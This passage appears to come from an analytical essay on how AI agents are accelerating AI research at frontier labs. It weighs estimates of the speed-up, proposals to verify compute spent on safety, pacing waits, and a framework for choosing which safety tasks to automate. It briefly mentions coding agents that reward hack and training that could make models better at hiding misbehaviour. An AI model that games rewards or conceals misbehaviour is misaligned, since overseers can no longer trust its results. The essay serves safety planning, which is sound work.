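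Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine METR's two figures into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. This matches a total speed-up of 2 raised to the power of 0.8, which is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total speed-up is only 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, and they estimate that 1.7 is five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI systems that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world will probably arrive in 2027.

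Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they have to do so 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. These figures follow if algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of it. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra continues with a range of 2 to 3.
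2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, Cotra estimates that labour now has to be about ten times as productive.

Cotra's tenfold estimate means that each researcher works ten times as fast, not that the company has ten times as many researchers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at 12 times on average. The two figures are close, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends on three uncertain assumptions.

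Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which differs from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45*

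If algorithms improve three times as fast as before and labour alone is responsible, labour must have become 7.4 times as productive. If the company also has twice as much computing power for research as the old trend would have given it, labour need only have become 4.2 times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI may still have prompted the extra spending on computing power, so the argument is more about what caused the acceleration than whether it happened.

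It is also unclear whether the trend has changed at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, because their scores continue the steeper trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Many safety questions have no clear answers, so even a well-established doubling on such tasks would be weak evidence of how fast people can answer those questions.

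### The missing figure for safety research

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's August study of automated alignment researchers compared agents with people on seven narrow problems but did not measure the overall pace of the company's safety research.

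Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's published estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research led by AI used about 12%. These figures are shares of computing power in a single week, not rates of progress. For example, safety's share would fall if a team found a way to run the same safety experiment on a tenth of the hardware.

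*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could verify such shares. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each as capabilities or non-capabilities work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, weighted by the computing power they use, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. If a tenth of the supposed safety compute went to mislabelled capabilities work, there would be only a 4% chance that all 30 sampled projects were genuine. The auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

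Dean and Larsen believe their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities research. If they mean 6% of all computing power, it is less useful for tracking safety research, because non-capabilities research takes up only 4% in their example of a company that isn't slowing down.

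To measure progress directly, a laboratory could set aside newly discovered failures, have experts match them for difficulty, and record how many days teams with and without agents take to produce a fix that passes tests they haven't seen. If teams without agents take 40 days on average and teams with agents take 16, agents speed up this kind of work by a factor of 2.5. The laboratory would have to repeat the comparison with each generation of models, because a harder set of failures could hide a real speed-up. It would also need separate tests for other work, such as developing theory or assessing evidence.

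A staff survey would be easier but much less reliable. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

### Why capabilities research may gain more

Capabilities researchers have better scores to optimise than safety researchers do. One is the pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An agent working on a new architecture can therefore use the loss to check whether it is making progress. Safety researchers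 have no score that predicts as well whether a model will behave safely in an untested situation.

Capabilities researchers also have more resources. If safety work gets about 6% of the computing power for research, a company can make far more attempts to improve a model's capabilities than its safety. This matters more as agents replace people, because agents also need computing power, so a safety team with a small share of the chips will also get a small share of the automated labour.

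Safety research may also lose more time than capabilities research to failures that appear only after a model has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect such failures to become more common. Capabilities researchers have the same difficulty when they train models for long tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. But capabilities researchers can still learn a lot from quick tests, because a gain in reasoning on short tasks often helps on long ones. Safety researchers can't rely on quick tests to find failures that take days to appear.

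Mistakes can also be harder to notice in safety research than in capabilities research. Users notice if a new training method makes a model worse at programming, but if it makes the model better at hiding misbehaviour, the test results may improve. Safety researchers therefore have to use a larger share of the time that agents save them for checking than capabilities researchers do.

### Why safety research may gain more

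Relatively few people do safety research, and much of it can use small models. If a shortage of labour limits it, agents should help it more than they help research limited by computing power. Greenblatt's formula can illustrate the size of this effect if we assume that safety research depends more on labour, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power. The value of 0.8 is invented, since nobody has estimated it.

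If labour becomes ten times as productive in both fields and computing power doesn't change, progress in algorithms speeds up by a factor of 3.5 and safety research by a factor of 6.3. Safety research loses that advantage if checking and human decisions limit its researchers' productivity gain to a factor of 4.9 or less. If capabilities researchers also get twice as much computing power for their experiments while safety researchers get no more, safety researchers must become 7.2 times as productive for their field to keep pace. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much of a safety researcher's work agents can take over.

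Automation already looks encouraging for some of that work, as the cheap searches in Anthropic's August study showed. Many known failures have public benchmarks, and the small field of safety research has probably tried fewer of the obvious ideas than large companies have in capabilities research. Results on small models may not carry over to the large models that matter, but testing a few of the best methods on a large model takes far less computing power than running the whole search on one.

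Safety researchers can also benefit from advances that capabilities researchers pay for, such as better coding agents, faster chips and tools for coordinating agents. Which field gains more depends on which had the greater shortage of what these advances provide. Cheaper labour tends to favour the field with too few people, while faster chips tend to favour the field that runs the largest experiments.

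Automation may help safety research less than capabilities research overall, even if it helps some parts of safety research more. Searching for fixes to measurable failures has most of the features that make capabilities research easy to automate, but assessing whether a new model is safe has almost none of them. The search for fixes also needs less computing power than capabilities research. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that automates only this search will soon spend most of its safety research time waiting for safety assessments.

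### Research that advances both fields

Some research advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a developer needs weak-to-strong supervision to get honest answers to questions that people can't check. The same method could help the developer train a model to design better drugs or chips, since people can't reliably grade those designs either. Similarly, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach models what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

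Fixes for misbehaviour can have the same effect. A coding agent that stops reward hacking is safer, but it also completes more of its tasks, so a company has a commercial reason to use it more widely. By contrast, a better test for deception helps people decide whether to trust a model but doesn't make the model much more capable.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule prevents a company from relabelling its most valuable experiments as safety research, but some important safety research would have to compete for a limited capabilities budget. A company under such a limit might drop weak-to-strong supervision before it dropped a more profitable project.

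A project that advances both safety and capabilities research is worthwhile if safety research gains more time than it loses. Suppose a method saves four months of necessary safety research and brings a dangerous system one month closer. Safety research gains three months, provided that the remaining work can use them. In Soares's toy model, it may not be able to if the method saves only parallelizable work. The loss also depends on whether capabilities researchers would have found the method anyway. If they would have found it two weeks later, publishing it now brings the dangerous system at most about two weeks closer, even if the method has a large effect on capabilities.

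Keeping a method private limits this effect to one company. Anthropic made its redactions to avoid speeding up its competitors, but a private safety method does not make their models safer. Researchers could instead publish the test and its results, so that other developers know what to look for, and delay publishing the parts of the training recipe that would most help them build stronger models.

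### Reserving computing power and time for safety

Anthropic has discussed options including reserving computing power for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI made an early version of the first commitment in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety work.

Reserving compute for safety research can speed it up by more than it slows capabilities research, because safety starts with a much smaller share. Suppose a company raises safety's share of research compute from 6% to 18% and the rest goes to capabilities, whose share falls from 94% to 82%. With the exponents used above and no change in labour, safety research goes 25% faster and progress in algorithms about 6% slower. If compute also supplies most of the labour, safety research could go up to three times as fast and progress in algorithms up to 13% slower.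 In practice, the safety team would also have to find enough good experiments and enough people to check them.

Limiting capabilities agents, by contrast, slows capabilities research even if the safety team can't use the freed chips. Dean and Larsen imagine a company that moves most of those chips to serving customers. In this example, capabilities research falls from 66% of the company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company loses less money than it would by switching the chips off, which may make the limit easier to accept.

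In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation needs the help of the one before, this would allow no more than about four to six generations a year, however fast the rest of the work became. But people and older models could continue capabilities research during the wait. If they are already working twice as fast, they would do as much of that research in 60 days as they used to do in 120.

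The wait helps more when a failure appears quickly. For the three-day failure in the earlier example, researchers can run 19 successive trials in 60 days and 29 in 90. For a failure that appears after a month, they can run only one or two. The safety team could get more done during the wait if it could use the new model as a research agent, since safety research would then get the better agents first. However, the team would be relying on a model whose safety it was still investigating.

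Kaplan discusses an alternative to a fixed wait, proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Unlike a 90-day wait, this would hold capabilities research at the limit until the safety work was done. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much more capable without reaching the limit. Somebody would also have to decide when the company had reached the milestone, but there is no accepted measure of safety progress, and the company has strong reasons to want a favourable answer.

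Lifland and colleagues consider the companies unprepared to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would most help safety work that must be done in sequence, because it provides time that extra agents can't. It would help less with research that has to study models nobody has trained yet.

### How to choose what to automate first

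A laboratory can decide which safety work to hand over by asking four questions about each task:

1. Can someone grade the result? If several good tests exist, agents can search for solutions by themselves. If experts have to judge each result, agents can produce candidates only as fast as the experts can assess them.
2. How soon does feedback arrive? Agents gain most when they can learn from each trial within hours. If it takes a week, the laboratory should think harder about which trials to run and start several at once.
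3. What does an undetected error cost? If a later check will probably catch it, speed is worth some mistakes. If other research or a release depends on the result, a person should check it first.
4. How much does the result advance capabilities? If two tasks help safety equally, the laboratory should start with the one that helps capabilities less. If an important task helps both, it can restrict who gets the method.

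Automating a task can waste more time than it saves if the result is wrong. Suppose agents save ten days by building a new test, but there is a 5% chance that the test measures the wrong thing and wastes 300 days of later work. The expected loss is 15 days, more than the agents save. If a person spends two days checking the test and lowers the risk to 1%, the expected loss falls to three days and the laboratory saves five days on average.

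Here is how the questions apply to four common tasks.

| Task | Gradable? | Feedback | Cost of an undetected error | Effect on capabilities | What to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a failure with good benchmarks | Yes | Usually hours | Moderate, if tests before release can catch it | Usually small | The whole search |
| Building new tests | Partly | Hours to days | High, because later work relies on the test | Small for most safety tests | Construction, but not the aim or final approval |
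| Scalable oversight | Only on questions with known answers | Hours to weeks | High, because it can mislead the training of other models | Potentially large | Experiments, but not the decision to rely on a method |
| Overall safety assessment | No | Possibly only after a disaster | Extreme | Small directly, but it permits further development | Gathering and criticising evidence |

The laboratory should fix benchmarked failures first, beginning with those that already have at least three different tests, plus one that the agents never see. It should postpone failures that take days to appear until it has worked through the quick ones, unless the slow ones are much more dangerous. It should consider the effect on capabilities more carefully when fixing reward hacking than when fixing privacy violations, because a fix for reward hacking is more likely to make the model a better research agent.

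New tests come second in the order of delegation, but people should start on them at once. The supply of good tests limits how many fixes agents can look for, and a person who spends a day writing a brief for a new test may give five agents a week of useful work. Agents can write the tasks, check that each is solvable and look for shortcuts. People should choose which failure to test for, and read a sample of the questions and responses before any agent optimises for the score.

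Agents can run the scalable oversight experiments that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, which use questions that only specialists can answer. A good result on these questions does not prove that the method works on questions whose answers nobody knows, so people have to decide how far to trust it. This research may also let developers train models on tasks that are now too hard to grade. That is a reason to consider what to publish, but hardly a reason to avoid the research, since laboratories cannot safely hand fuzzy tasks to agents without it.

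The overall safety assessment should come last. Agents can already collect the evidence, repeat analyses with one study left out, and look for assumptions that several studies share. One team of agents could also argue against release and another for it. People should decide how much weight to give the evidence and have the authority to delay the model's release if they need more time.
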